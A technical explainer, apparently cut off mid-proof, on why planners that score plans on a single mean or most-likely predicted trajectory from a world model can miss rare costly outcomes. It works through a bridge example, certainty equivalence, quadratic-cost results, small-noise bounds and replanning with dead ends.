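# Planning on one predicted trajectory or on many sampled ones: when rare, costly outcomes are missed

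## What does it mean to plan on one predicted future, or on many?

In robotics and in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards or penalties), planning means choosing actions by predicting their results. A planner uses a model of the world to predict what would follow from each candidate sequence of actions, scores how bad that would be, and compares the scores. If the model predicts a single certain future for each candidate, the planner scores that future. If the future is uncertain, the planner can score each candidate on one representative future or on many randomly drawn ones. Using many takes more computation but can reveal outcomes that the representative future leaves out.

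A plan here is a sequence of actions $u_0, \dots, u_{H-1}$ over a horizon of $H$ steps. Unless stated otherwise, the planner fixes the whole sequence before seeing how any step turns out. The state $s_t$ describes the situation at step $t$, such as a robot's position and speed. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Researchers now often learn this model from data and call it a world model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to an early design by Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Running the model forward under a plan produces a sequence of states called a trajectory, and one such simulated run is a rollout. A cost function assigns the trajectory a number, where lower is better, usually by adding up a penalty for each step based on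 things like time, fuel, damage or distance from the goal.

Planners often generate candidate plans by random search. In random shooting, the crudest method, the planner draws action sequences at random, scores them all and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method keeps the top few, fits a bell curve to them, draws new sequences from that curve and repeats. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes both methods. This sampling varies only the actions, so a planner can try ten thousand plans and still score each one on a single predicted trajectory.

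Most such planners execute only the first part of a plan, observe the result and plan again from there. Engineers call this model-predictive control, or simply replanning. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compared replanning from fresh observations with starting each new plan from the planner's own predicted state. Fresh observations raised success from 23% to 30% of episodes with five-step rollouts, and from 36% to 52% with thirty-step rollouts. Replanning lets a planner recover from a bad prediction, unless the first action has already made recovery impossible.

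Uncertainty about the future can be mild, with outcomes scattered around one central value, or the future can split into distinct outcomes. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a robot approaching an obstacle, which it may pass on the left or the right depending on hidden intent, noise or some variable it doesn't observe. Such dynamics are multimodal, meaning that the same state and action can lead to two or more well-separated outcomes, or branches. The average of the two routes may run straight through the obstacle.

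Partial observability is the condition in which the planner's observations do not reveal everything that affects the outcome. The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the true state stays hidden and the planner receives only observations that depend on it. It then has to work from a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state given everything observed and done so far:

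$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid \text{observations and actions up to time } t).$$

Bayes' rule updates the belief as observations arrive. In principle, the belief contains all the information from the past that an optimal planner needs, though Murphy calls computing it and the corresponding optimal policy "wildly intractable". Partial observability and multimodal dynamics often occur together, because a hidden fact with two possible values leaves the planner with more than one possible future to predict, even if the world is deterministic.

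### A bridge that may have failed

Suppose a robot has to cross a river. The short route goes over a bridge and costs 10 if the bridge is intact. With probability 0.02, the bridge has already failed, and trying to cross it costs 1,000. The robot cannot tell from where it stands whether the bridge has failed. A detour always costs 15.

In a dynamics model, we can code the end state of the bridge plan as 0 if the robot has crossed and 1 if it has fallen. The cost function returns 10 for end states up to 0.5 and 1,000 for anything above. It needs a threshold because a model with real-valued states can predict values between 0 and 1, even though only 0 and 1 ever occur. We also assume that the model is exactly right and gives a fall its true probability of 0.02, so any bad decision comes from how the planner uses the prediction.

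### Three uses of one predictive distribution

Ideally the planner would minimise the expected cost of the plan,

$$J(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(s_{t+1}, u_t)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over all the trajectories that could follow. With a neural network as the dynamics model, nobody can usually compute this exactly. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, a paper from January of that year, sets out the common substitutes. VJEPA is a variant of the joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of model that predicts a compressed representation of the future and skips the pixels. The variant outputs a probability distribution over such representations where earlier versions output a single one.

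Write the model's distribution over next states as $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, u_t)$ and its mean as $\mu(s_t, u_t)$. The planner can roll the mean forward, feeding each predicted mean back in as if it were the state that had actually occurred:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \mu(\hat{s}_t, u_t).$$

It can instead roll the most likely next state forward (the MAP state, for "maximum a posteriori"):

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s'} \, p(s' \mid \hat{s}_t, u_t).$$

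Either way the result is one trajectory, and the plan's score is the cost of that trajectory. Or the planner can draw $M$ random rollouts of the same plan and average their costs:

$$s^{(m)}_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s^{(m)}_t, u_t), \qquad J_M(u) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c\big(s^{(m)}_{t+1}, u_t\big).$$

As $M$ grows, $J_M$ approaches the expected cost under the model. The price is $M$ times as much simulation per plan.

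For all three, rolling the mean forward does not in general produce the mean of the possible trajectories. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) derives that the next mean is the average of the model's outputs over all possible current states. This equals the model's output at the average state if the model is affine (linear plus a constant), but generally not otherwise. For example, if the state is equally likely to be −1 or +1 and the dynamics square it, the next state is certain to be 1, but the mean rollout starts at 0 and stays there.

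The most likely trajectory can also differ from the one found by picking the most likely next state at each step. Suppose the first step leads to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4, and that A then splits evenly into two successors while B has only one. Picking the most likely next state at each step leads through A, along a path with probability 0.3, but the complete path through B has probability 0.4.

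The pseudocode in Huang's VJEPA paper does not follow the averaging formula. It draws many random plans, samples one future for each, and selects the plan whose sampled future has the lowest cost, so it never averages over several futures of the same plan.

### The cost of the average and the average of the costs

For the bridge plan the mean end state is $0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 1 = 0.02$. This is far below the threshold, so the cost function returns 10. The most likely end state is 0, and the cost function returns 10 again. Both shortcuts compare 10 with 15 and send the robot over the bridge. The expected cost is

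$$0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 29.8,$$

nearly twice the cost of the detour. Over a thousand such trips the robot would fall about twenty times, for a total cost of around 29,800 against 15,000 by the detour.

| Plan | Cost of mean trajectory | Cost of most likely trajectory | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 10 | 29.8 |
| Detour | 15 | 15 | 15 |

What went wrong with the mean is the order of operations. The mean-trajectory planner averages the outcomes first and then asks what the average outcome costs. Expected cost requires pricing every outcome first and averaging the prices. Huang's MDN-VJEPA paper writes the two quantities as

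$$J_{\text{mean}}(u) = C(\mathbb{E}[Z], u) \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_{\text{dist}}(u) = \mathbb{E}[C(Z, u)],$$

with $Z$ the future trajectory and $C$ its total cost, and points out that for nonlinear costs they generally differ. The same trained model can therefore lead to different decisions depending on which of them the planner computes.

In the bridge example, planning on the mean state fails because the cost is nonlinear. If the cost rose in a straight line from 10 at state 0 to 1,000 at state 1, the mean state of 0.02 would cost $10 + 990 \times 0.02 = 29.8$, which is the correct expected cost. With the threshold, the mean state falls on the low-cost side, so the bridge scores 10 and would still score 10 if the 1,000 were a million. The most likely trajectory omits the fallen branch entirely, so planning on it fails whatever the shape of the cost function.

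These errors occur over a wide range of probabilities. The bridge is worth taking only if the chance of failure is below $5/990$, or about half a percent, but a planner using either shortcut takes it whenever that chance is below one half. Anywhere between those two figures, the planner picks the wrong route.

A planner that samples many futures scores each one, then averages the scores. If exactly one of 50 rollouts of the bridge plan includes a fall, the average is $(49 \times 10 + 1{,}000)/50 = 29.8$, and the planner takes the detour. If none includes a fall, the average is 10, the same misleading score as before.

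### An older name, and the claim

Planning on one representative future is much older than world models. Economists and control engineers call it certainty equivalence. Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, describe it as setting the uncertainty equal to its expected value given the observations. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) credit the term to Herbert Simon, in 1956. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that under certain conditions a policy maker who replaces every uncertain element by its mean takes the same first-period action as one who maximises expected utility.

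The name also covers replacing an uncertain present state with a single estimate. In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) take the best policy for a system whose state is fully visible and give it an estimate of a hidden state as though the estimate had no error. The estimate may be the mean of the belief or its most likely value. The robot at the river would treat "98% likely to be standing" as "standing". Such policies are not optimal in general, and the paper's main result bounds how much they lose when costs and dynamics are smooth. The bridge's cost jumps by 990 at the threshold, so such a bound would be little help there.

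Van de Water and Willems also found that replacing every random quantity by its mean can give different results for the same system, depending on how the system is written. Let $a$ be a random non-negative number and $b$ its square root, so that $x = a$ and $x = b^2$ describe the same system. If $a$ is 0 or 4 with equal chance, its mean is 2, and the first version gives $x = 2$. The mean of $b$ is 1, so the second version gives $x = 1$. This is a particular problem for learned world models, because training determines the coordinates of the state, and the mean future may depend on those coordinates.

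Planning on the mean can also give a rare outcome too much weight. In an example from the lecture notes, a planner must choose −1 or +1 and is penalized by the distance between its choice and a random target. With the rare outcome's probability set to 0.02, the target is at −1 with probability 0.98 and at 49 with probability 0.02. The mean target is 0, where the target never is. Both choices are equally far from 0, so a planner that uses only the mean may choose +1, which has an expected distance of 2.92 from the target, compared with 1 for −1.

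Huang's VJEPA paper says that planning on the mean or most likely trajectory is often effective when the predictive distribution has a single peak and the uncertainty is weak or roughly the same for every action. Huang considers sampling useful under multimodal dynamics or partial observability, where committing to one trajectory "can ignore low-probability but potentially high-cost outcomes". Sampling also suits robust or risk-sensitive planning, Huang adds, because the planner can keep the same rollouts and change only the rule that combines their costs (for example, by averaging only the worst few percent, a rule known as CVaR).

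The claim is true as worded, because "can ignore" needs only one example, and the bridge is one. It is less clear how much a planner's designer should conclude from it. The paper proves a theorem about when the mean is good enough, but its experiment, on a toy linear system with distracting noise, tests what the learned representation retains, not the choice between plans. Huang also doesn't claim that sampling will find the rare outcome, and for any fixed $M$ there is some chance that it won't.

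## When is one predicted trajectory enough?

For most uncertain plans, the cost of the mean trajectory differs from the expected cost. But a planner only needs to rank its plans correctly, and an error that is the same for every plan doesn't change the ranking. The main exact result in favour of single-trajectory planning relies on the error being constant in this way.

### Quadratic costs

Huang proves the result for a single step in the VJEPA paper. Suppose the next state $Z$ follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve, possibly in many dimensions) with mean $\mu(u)$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the spread. The action $u$ moves the mean but has no effect on the spread. The cost is quadratic:

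$$c(Z, u) = (Z - z^*)^\top Q\,(Z - z^*) + r(u).$$

Here $z^*$ is the target, $Q$ weights misses in each direction (no miss may lower the cost), and $r(u)$ is any penalty on the action itself. Under these assumptions, the action with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest cost at the mean. A Gaussian peaks at its mean, so planning on the most likely state gives the same action.

To see why, write $Z = \mu(u) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ averages to zero, and expand:

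$$(Z - z^*)^\top Q (Z - z^*) = (\mu - z^*)^\top Q (\mu - z^*) + 2\,\varepsilon^\top Q (\mu - z^*) + \varepsilon^\top Q\, \varepsilon.$$

The middle term averages to zero. The last averages to $\operatorname{tr}(Q\Sigma)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of $Q\Sigma$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[c(Z, u)] = c(\mu(u), u) + \operatorname{tr}(Q\Sigma).$$

In one dimension, this means that the average squared miss equals the square of the average miss plus the variance. A planner that uses only the mean underestimates the expected loss of each action by $\operatorname{tr}(Q\Sigma)$. If $\Sigma$ is the same for every action, the underestimate is also the same, so the planner still picks the right action.

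The certainty equivalence of Simon and Theil is the same principle, applied to quadratic objectives. Control engineers use it for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Bozkurt and colleagues note that it is optimal in this setting even when the state is hidden, provided the controller's state estimate minimizes mean squared error. Theil's version covered only the first-period action, but a planner that replans at every step executes only the first action of each plan.

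The proof assumes only that $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, so the identity also holds for non-Gaussian distributions, including one with two widely separated peaks. Huang lists multimodal predictions among the cases where sampling becomes important. That is right for planning on the most likely state, but under a quadratic cost, multimodality alone does not make planning on the mean worse.

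A boat has to land at a dock across a river. With probability 0.6 the water is still and the boat lands where it aims. With probability 0.4 a current carries it 10 metres downstream. The cost is the square of its distance from the dock when it lands. The average drift is 4 metres, so a planner that uses the mean aims 4 metres upstream of the dock. The boat then lands either 4 metres upstream or 6 metres downstream, but its expected cost of $0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 36 = 24$ is the lowest that any aim can achieve. A planner that uses the most likely outcome assumes still water and aims straight at the dock, so its expected cost is $0.4 \times 100 = 40$.

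Now change only the cost. A landing within a metre of the dock costs nothing, and any other landing costs 50.

| Aim | Where the boat lands | Expected squared miss | Expected cost if only a landing within a metre counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m upstream (mean) | 4 m upstream or 6 m downstream | 24 | 50 |
| Straight at the dock (most likely) | at the dock or 10 m downstream | 40 | 20 |

The planner that uses the mean now misses every time, even though it predicts a cost of zero. The river and the model are the same as before, so a designer could not determine which shortcut is safe by inspecting the model's predictions alone.

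### When the spread depends on the action

Planning on the mean fails for the bridge even without the threshold in its cost function. Suppose the cost is instead quadratic, $990 z^2 + r(u)$, where $r(u)$ is 10 for the bridge and 15 for the detour. A safe crossing still costs 10 and a fall still costs 1,000. At the mean state of 0.02, the bridge plan scores $990 \times 0.0004 + 10 = 10.396$. The variance of its end state is $0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0196$, so the trace term is $990 \times 0.0196 = 19.404$. The two add up to 29.8, the correct expected cost, as the identity requires.

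The planner still compares 10.396 with 15 and takes the bridge. The identity holds, but the omitted term no longer cancels because only the bridge has variance. If a landslide gave the detour the same 2% chance of the same loss, the planner would underestimate both routes by 19.404 and would be right to prefer the bridge.

More generally, suppose plan A looks cheaper than plan B at the mean. Under a quadratic cost, the planner chooses wrongly exactly when

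$$c(\mu_B, B) - c(\mu_A, A) < \operatorname{tr}(Q\Sigma_A) - \operatorname{tr}(Q\Sigma_B).$$

For the two routes, the left side is 4.604 and the right side is 19.404. If a model predicts the covariance for each action, the planner can correct each score by adding $\operatorname{tr}(Q\Sigma(u))$, which gives the exact expected cost without sampling. This correction works only for quadratic costs. With the original threshold, any multiple of the variance added to the score would be a guess.

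In practice, actions often affect the spread. Driving faster usually makes the stopping point less certain, and waiting for more information usually reduces uncertainty about the future. The theorem's assumption is most plausible when the noise, such as sensor noise or a steady vibration, comes from outside the system and equally affects every action the planner might take.

### More than one step

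In a corollary, Huang extends the theorem to multi-step plans. The corollary still assumes quadratic costs and Gaussian steps, and it also assumes that actions don't affect the state's covariance at any point in the rollout. According to the corollary, the planner can then roll the mean forward and choose the plan whose single trajectory has the lowest cost.

The proof has a gap because it treats the rolled-forward mean as the true expected state. The two generally differ unless the dynamics are affine, and a two-step example shows that the difference can change the planner's choice. Let the first state follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the planner does. Let the second state be the sum of the first state squared, the planner's action $u$, and a little Gaussian noise. The cost is the square of the second state.

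This example meets every condition that Huang lists, because $u$ shifts the second state without changing its variance. In the mean rollout, the first state is 0 and so is its square, so planning on that rollout gives $u = 0$. But the square of the first state is 1 on average, so the best action is $u = -1$, and choosing $u = 0$ instead raises the expected cost by 1.

The corollary does hold for dynamics of the form $Z_{k+1} = A Z_k + B(u_k) + \varepsilon_k$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix, $B$ can be any function of the action, and the noise $\varepsilon_k$ averages to zero and does not depend on the actions. The rolled-forward mean is then the true mean. If each step's noise is independent of what came before, the covariance evolves as

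$$\operatorname{Cov}(Z_{k+1}) = A \operatorname{Cov}(Z_k) A^\top + \operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon_k),$$

which contains no action at all. If $A$ itself depended on the action, some actions would amplify earlier deviations more than others, and the trace terms would stop cancelling. Huang names linear dynamics with Gaussian noise as one example of a suitable system. For the corollary as written, linearity in the state should be a requirement.

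Neural networks are almost never linear in their state, so for most learned world models the exact result holds for at most one step. Longer mean rollouts can be justified only as approximations.

### Small noise

Planning on one predicted trajectory can be close to optimal when the noise is small. *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a controller that plans as if there were no noise but replans from the true state at every step. The noise is scaled by a factor $\sigma$, which works like a standard deviation. If the dynamics and costs are smooth and there are no constraints, the controller's expected cost exceeds that of the best possible policy by an amount of order $\sigma^4$. Halving a small amount of noise therefore cuts this excess about sixteenfold.

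The fourth power comes from squaring an error of order $\sigma^2$. Noise that averages to zero has no first-order effect, so it shifts the best action only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. A smooth cost function is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small error in the action raises the cost roughly in proportion to the square of that error.

We can see both in a one-step problem. Let the next state be $x = u + \sigma w$, with $w$ a standard Gaussian, and let the cost be $e^x - x$, which is lowest at $x = 0$ and rises much faster on the right than on the left. A planner that ignores the noise picks $u = 0$. The expected cost is $e^{u + \sigma^2/2} - u$, so the best action is $u = -\sigma^2/2$. Ignoring the noise therefore raises the expected cost by $e^{\sigma^2/2} - 1 - \sigma^2/2$, or about $\sigma^4/8$ when $\sigma$ is small.

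| Noise level $\sigma$ | Best achievable expected cost | Extra cost of ignoring the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.39 |

The improvement from sampling fifty rollouts per plan is too small to justify the extra computation at $\sigma = 0.2$, but ignoring the noise more than doubles the cost at $\sigma = 2$.

Wendell Fleming was studying control under small noise as early as 1971, and several groups have since reached similar conclusions by different routes. Liptser, Runggaldier and Taksar, in *Deterministic approximation for stochastic control problems*, show that the optimal control of a deterministic approximation becomes optimal for the noisy system in the limit of weak noise and fast fluctuations. Wang, Parunandi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, expand the expected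 cost in powers of a noise parameter $\epsilon$,

$$J = J^0 + \epsilon^2 J^1 + \epsilon^4 J^2 + \cdots,$$

once for the best policy and once for the policy that is best without noise. The first two terms agree, so the policies differ only from $\epsilon^4$ onwards.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a recipe. The planner computes one sequence of actions $\bar{u}_t$ for the noiseless system, together with the states $\bar{x}_t$ it should pass through. During execution it applies

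$$u_t = \bar{u}_t + K_t (x_t - \bar{x}_t),$$

where $K_t$ is a matrix of correction factors, and computes a new sequence only when the system has drifted far from the old one. The guarantee belongs to this combination. A fixed sequence of actions that never responds to what happens has no such protection, and Messerer and colleagues draw the same distinction.

How small the noise must be depends on the problem and can't be determined from the order of the error alone. *Experiments with Tractable Feedback in Robotic Planning under Uncertainty* (2020) also derives second-order and fourth-order guarantees, but for strong noise it adds what it describes as "a rudimentary analysis".

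The fourth-power relationship can also fail when some states are off limits, as Messerer and colleagues show with a numerical example. Suppose a robot walks beside a ledge. Each metre it keeps away from the edge adds a penalty of 1, a fall adds 1,000, and its position varies around the planned one with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A planner that ignores the noise keeps the robot exactly at the edge, because the predicted position is still on the ledge. The robot then falls half the time, for an expected penalty of about 500. If it instead plans to stay 0.9 metres away, it falls with probability 0.00135, and the expected total penalty is about 2.25. The noise has a single peak and is the same for every action, so a hard limit can make single-trajectory planning fail even without branching.

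The bridge raises a subtler problem, because rare noise is not the same as small noise. The standard deviation of the bridge's end state is only 0.14, which looks small. In the form that Messerer and colleagues use, the end state's deviation from its mean is 0.14 times a random variable that equals 7 with probability 0.02 and $-1/7$ with probability 0.98. Their theorem describes what happens as the factor 0.14 shrinks while the random variable stays fixed. That moves the fallen state closer to the mean, and once the factor is below about 0.07, the "fall" lands on the safe side of the threshold. Making a real bridge safer would instead lower the probability of a fall and leave the loss at 1,000, and the small-noise theorems don't describe that limit.

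The bound from Bozkurt and colleagues, which concerns errors in estimating a hidden state, does shrink as failures become rarer, but it is too loose to help here. In a one-step problem, it limits the loss to $2L\eta$, where $\eta$ is the average distance between the true state and the estimate, and $L$ is the most that the cost can change per unit of distance. If we code the bridge's condition as 0 (standing) or 1 (failed) and the robot always assumes 0, then $\eta = 0.02$, $L = 990$, and the bound is 39.6. The actual loss is $29.8 - 15 = 14.8$, so the bound holds, but it is more than twice the cost of the detour.

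### Replanning and dead ends

Another argument for planning on a single trajectory is that a wrong prediction needn't do much damage if the planner soon detects the error. Murphy gives this as a reason for the popularity of model-predictive control, particularly where the dynamics are deterministic. The most striking evidence comes from a 2004 competition.

In the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, programs tried to solve puzzles in which actions had random effects. A server simulated each puzzle, and a program had up to 30 attempts at reaching the goal. Most entrants reasoned explicitly about probabilities, but the winner, FF-Replan, did not. It replaced each random action with a deterministic one that always produced the most likely effect, then gave the simplified puzzle to FF, a fast conventional planner (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007, *FF-Replan*). It followed FF's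 plan until something unexpected happened, then called FF again from the new state.

FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 attempts on twelve of the fourteen problems about stacking blocks or delivering boxes. It never reached the goal on the other two, and Yoon and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to FF running out of time. The problems suited FF-Replan because an action's intended effect was always the most likely one, and the program could always try again when an action dropped a block on the table or sent a truck to the wrong city.

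Two driving puzzles from the same competition come close to a controlled experiment. In the first, a car may get a flat tyre, and a flat tyre with no spare to hand ends the trip. One route has spares along it and the other doesn't. FF-Replan succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts, while one rival succeeded in all 30. The second puzzle is similar, except that the driver can pay to have a spare delivered, and FF-Replan succeeded every time. Its plans ignored flat tyres in both puzzles, but a flat tyre could end the trip for good only in the first.

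Planning on the most likely effect can also miss a rare success. In a travel puzzle, each journey needed a finishing action that usually did nothing but occasionally worked, so the right strategy was to keep trying it. FF-Replan planned as if the action never worked, so it found no route to the goal and failed all 30 attempts.

Yoon and colleagues later built a version that turned every possible effect into a separate deterministic action, so that FF could choose among them. This still produces a single trajectory, and a very optimistic one. It solved the travel puzzle in all 30 attempts. On the problems of the 2006 competition, which it did not officially enter, it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine categories. But in an "exploding blocks" puzzle from 2004, where putting down a block could destroy the table, neither version reached the goal in more than five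 of 30 attempts. The optimistic version's model included the explosions, but its plans assumed they would not happen.

FF-Replan's developers thought it won because most of the competition's problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. They suggested running a replanner on new problems in future to check that they could defeat it. They also tried simulating each action several times, letting FF-Replan continue from there, and averaging the results. This improved on plain FF-Replan by a significant margin in the 2006 version of exploding blocks.

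Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out to characterise the problems on which this kind of replanning does worse than planning with probabilities. The essay *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions informally. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the planner's choices must affect which path it ends up on. There must also be a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached, that the planner can avoid by choosing well. That choice must not be trivial, meaning that both the riskier and the safer action must leave some chance of success. If any of these conditions is missing, a planner that ignores the probabilities can still do as well as one that uses them.

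Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Passers-by will put it back if asked. Climbing down without it is fatal 40% of the time. A planner that keeps only the most likely effect of each action models the climb as always succeeding. It chooses to climb because that takes fewer steps than calling for help. Replanning doesn't prevent the death because it happens only after the fall.

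One deterministic version of the puzzle does give the right answer. It assigns each effect a cost equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, so the lowest-cost path is the most probable one. Climbing costs $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ and calling for help costs nothing. The same method would also send the robot on the detour, since $-\ln 0.98$ is above zero. But it would do so however long the detour was and however small the chance of failure, because it uses only the probability of success along one path and ignores what the outcomes cost. With a failure probability of 0.001, the bridge has an expected cost of 10.99, well below the detour's 15, and the method would still reject it.

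The bridge example meets all three conditions because the robot has two routes, can choose freely between them, and cannot continue after a fall. Replanning helps only if the robot can still turn back when it learns that the bridge has failed.

These conditions also assume that success means reaching the goal, as it did in the competition. If a planner also has to keep costs down, it can do worse than others even when there are no dead ends. If the robot could climb out of the river after its fall, replanning would always get it across eventually, but the fall would still have cost 1,000. In the 2006 blocks puzzles, the optimistic FF-Replan averaged about 73 actions on its successful attempts, while another planner that solved every problem averaged 37.

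### Deterministic world models in practice

Many recent planners that use learned models still rely on deterministic predictions, often with good results. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, compared deterministic models with stochastic ones on five simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball in a cup, and making a two-legged walker and a humanoid move. They trained every model on a fixed set of recorded episodes and gave it to the same kind of planner, which they had tuned on the true simulator. On the first four tasks, the planner earned only slightly less reward with either kind of model than with the simulator. On the humanoid, it failed with both, because it found actions that made the body float in mid-air inside the model.

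In an earlier study, Chua and colleagues found that stochastic models did better than deterministic ones. Lutter and colleagues found the same when they trained the deterministic models to predict one step ahead. But deterministic models trained on predictions several steps long matched or beat the stochastic ones, and three to five steps worked best. The deterministic models also did better when the researchers moved the models to a different task or made the planner replan less often.

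Two details limit what we can conclude from this about single-trajectory planning. First, the main comparison used ensembles, in which several networks learn from the same data and the planner averages the reward over their separate predictions. This is a form of planning on several futures, though they differ because of the model's uncertainty rather than chance in the world. A single deterministic network still solved the four tasks, but using an ensemble doubled the reward on the ball and cup and raised it by up to 20% on the others. Second, most experiments of this kind use deterministic environments, as Lutter and colleagues point out, so a single prediction has no rare random outcome to miss.

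Planning with joint-embedding models has also worked with deterministic prediction. In the VJEPA paper, Huang reviews earlier systems and finds that all of them use it. Terver and colleagues used one such system to plan navigation and manipulation tasks, and it matched or outperformed models that reconstruct their observations. Bardes and colleagues trained another on internet video, added a small component that predicts the effects of actions, and planned robot manipulation without training on the specific task. Huang argues for a probabilistic alternative but still describes the evidence that these systems can support planning and control as strong.

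One reason to plan on a single predicted trajectory is that it leaves more computation for searching over plans. With a budget of 10,000 rollouts, a planner can try 10,000 plans once each or 200 plans 50 times each. If the dynamics are smooth and nearly deterministic, trying more plans will often help more than scoring each one more accurately. Evidence from settings with little noise suggests that the gain from averaging may be too small to measure.

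The choice of cost also helps. These planners usually score a plan by how close its predicted representation comes to that of a goal. If they use squared distance, the cost is quadratic and the identity from the start of this section applies. Only nonlinear dynamics and action-dependent spread can then make a single trajectory inadequate. But such a cost may understate how bad a disaster is, because a fallen robot scores badly only to the extent that its representation lies far from the goal's. Under squared distance, a fall that should cost a hundred times as much as a crossing must lie ten times as far from the goal, and nothing in the training guarantees that it will.

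## How can a single prediction hide a dangerous outcome?

The planner at the river had the right probabilities but ignored most of them. Many learned world models don't contain those probabilities at all. Engineers usually train deterministic models to minimise squared error, and the single prediction that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes.

*Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) shows this with a coin toss. Suppose the same situation and action lead to outcome $y_L$ half the time and $y_R$ the other half, and the model has to output one value $\hat{y}$. Its average squared error is

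$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y_L - \hat{y})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(y_R - \hat{y})^2,$$

which is lowest at the midpoint. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, gives the general version. As with quadratic costs, the expected squared error is the squared distance between the output and the mean, plus the variance of the outcomes. The model can influence only the distance, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network it settles on the mean. For the bridge it would output 0.02 and keep a squared error of 0.0196. It would arrive at the same two numbers if the end state followed a bell curve around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.14, in which case almost nobody would ever fall. Bishop points out that least squares cannot tell such cases apart.

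Other training objectives give other summaries, and minimising absolute error gives the median. For the coin toss, every value between the two outcomes is a median, so the midpoint is still among the best answers. For the bridge, though, the median is 0, so the model would predict a safe crossing and leave out the fall. Song, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Branch-JEPA* that changing the loss changes which summary the model outputs, but a single point still can't represent several separate outcomes. The same limit applies to a network that computes several candidate futures internally and then blends them into one.

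### False alarms and false reassurance

Suppose a robot is equally likely to pass one metre to the left or right of an obstacle's centre, and the obstacle extends 0.3 metres to each side. The mean route goes through the centre, so a planner that uses it predicts a certain collision and rejects the plan, even though neither possible route hits the obstacle.

*The Flaw of Averages*, a book by Sam Savage, describes the opposite error. A drunk staggers down the middle of a busy highway, and his average position is the centre line. He would be safe there, but he spends his time on either side of it, among the cars. When Savage told this to a group of bank executives in 1995, one of them realised why the bank kept overspending on staff bonuses. In a simplified version of her example, employees sell 200 accounts on average, and anyone who sells 201 or more gets $1,000. An employee with average sales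 gets nothing, but if half the staff sell more than 200, the average bonus is $500.

Both errors are possible whenever costs are nonlinear, but for rare events the usual one is false reassurance. If there are two branches and one has probability $p$, the mean lies a fraction $p$ of the way from the other branch to that one. An even split puts the mean halfway between the branches, where it may match neither, but a 2% chance of a crash leaves it very close to the safe outcome.

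Longer rollouts make this worse. After the first step, the model has to predict what follows from an average state, which may never have occurred in its training data. At the bridge that state is 0.02, which is so close to 0 that a network will probably continue with whatever normally follows a safe crossing, and the rest of the rollout will no longer reflect the possible fall. The number of futures that one trajectory must represent can also grow quickly. In one of the flow-matching paper's tests, shapes move around a box. Each time a shape hits a wall, it is equally likely to bounce normally or reverse, so there are 1,024 possible histories after ten collisions.

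### What the most likely trajectory leaves out

In the obstacle example, the most likely trajectory passes on the left or the right, as the robot really would. But the other possible trajectories can together be much more probable than that one.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated agent crosses patches of ice and can fall through at every step. The chance of falling is set so that a typical crossing fails half the time, which means 8.3% per step for a crossing of eight steps. On a patch twice as wide, with the same chance per step, the agent falls through in three attempts out of four, but each particular fall (at the first step, at the second and so on) has a probability of at most 8.3%. The safe crossing, at 25%, is therefore still the most likely trajectory.

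Continuous states add a further problem, because the "most likely" outcome is then the highest peak of the probability density. Suppose a safe landing has probability 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, while a crash has probability 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the two distributions are well apart, the density peaks at about 1.20 for the safe landing and 0.56 for the crash. The planner therefore predicts a safe landing, even though a crash is more probable, because the safe outcomes are less spread out.

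### The mean trap

Chowdhury and colleagues call the averaging failure the "mean trap" and prove that more search cannot fix it. Their theorem concerns a mean-only planner, which knows only the mean next state for each state and action about the dynamics. It may use any cost function, search for any length of time and replan at every step. The objective is to minimise the expected time to the goal in an episode of $L$ steps, where an agent that never arrives is counted as taking $L$ steps.

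The proof constructs two environments. In both, the agent starts by choosing whether to cross some ice or take a detour, and it can't change routes afterwards. Let $z_c$ be the state after a safe first step onto the ice and $z_f$ the state after a fall.

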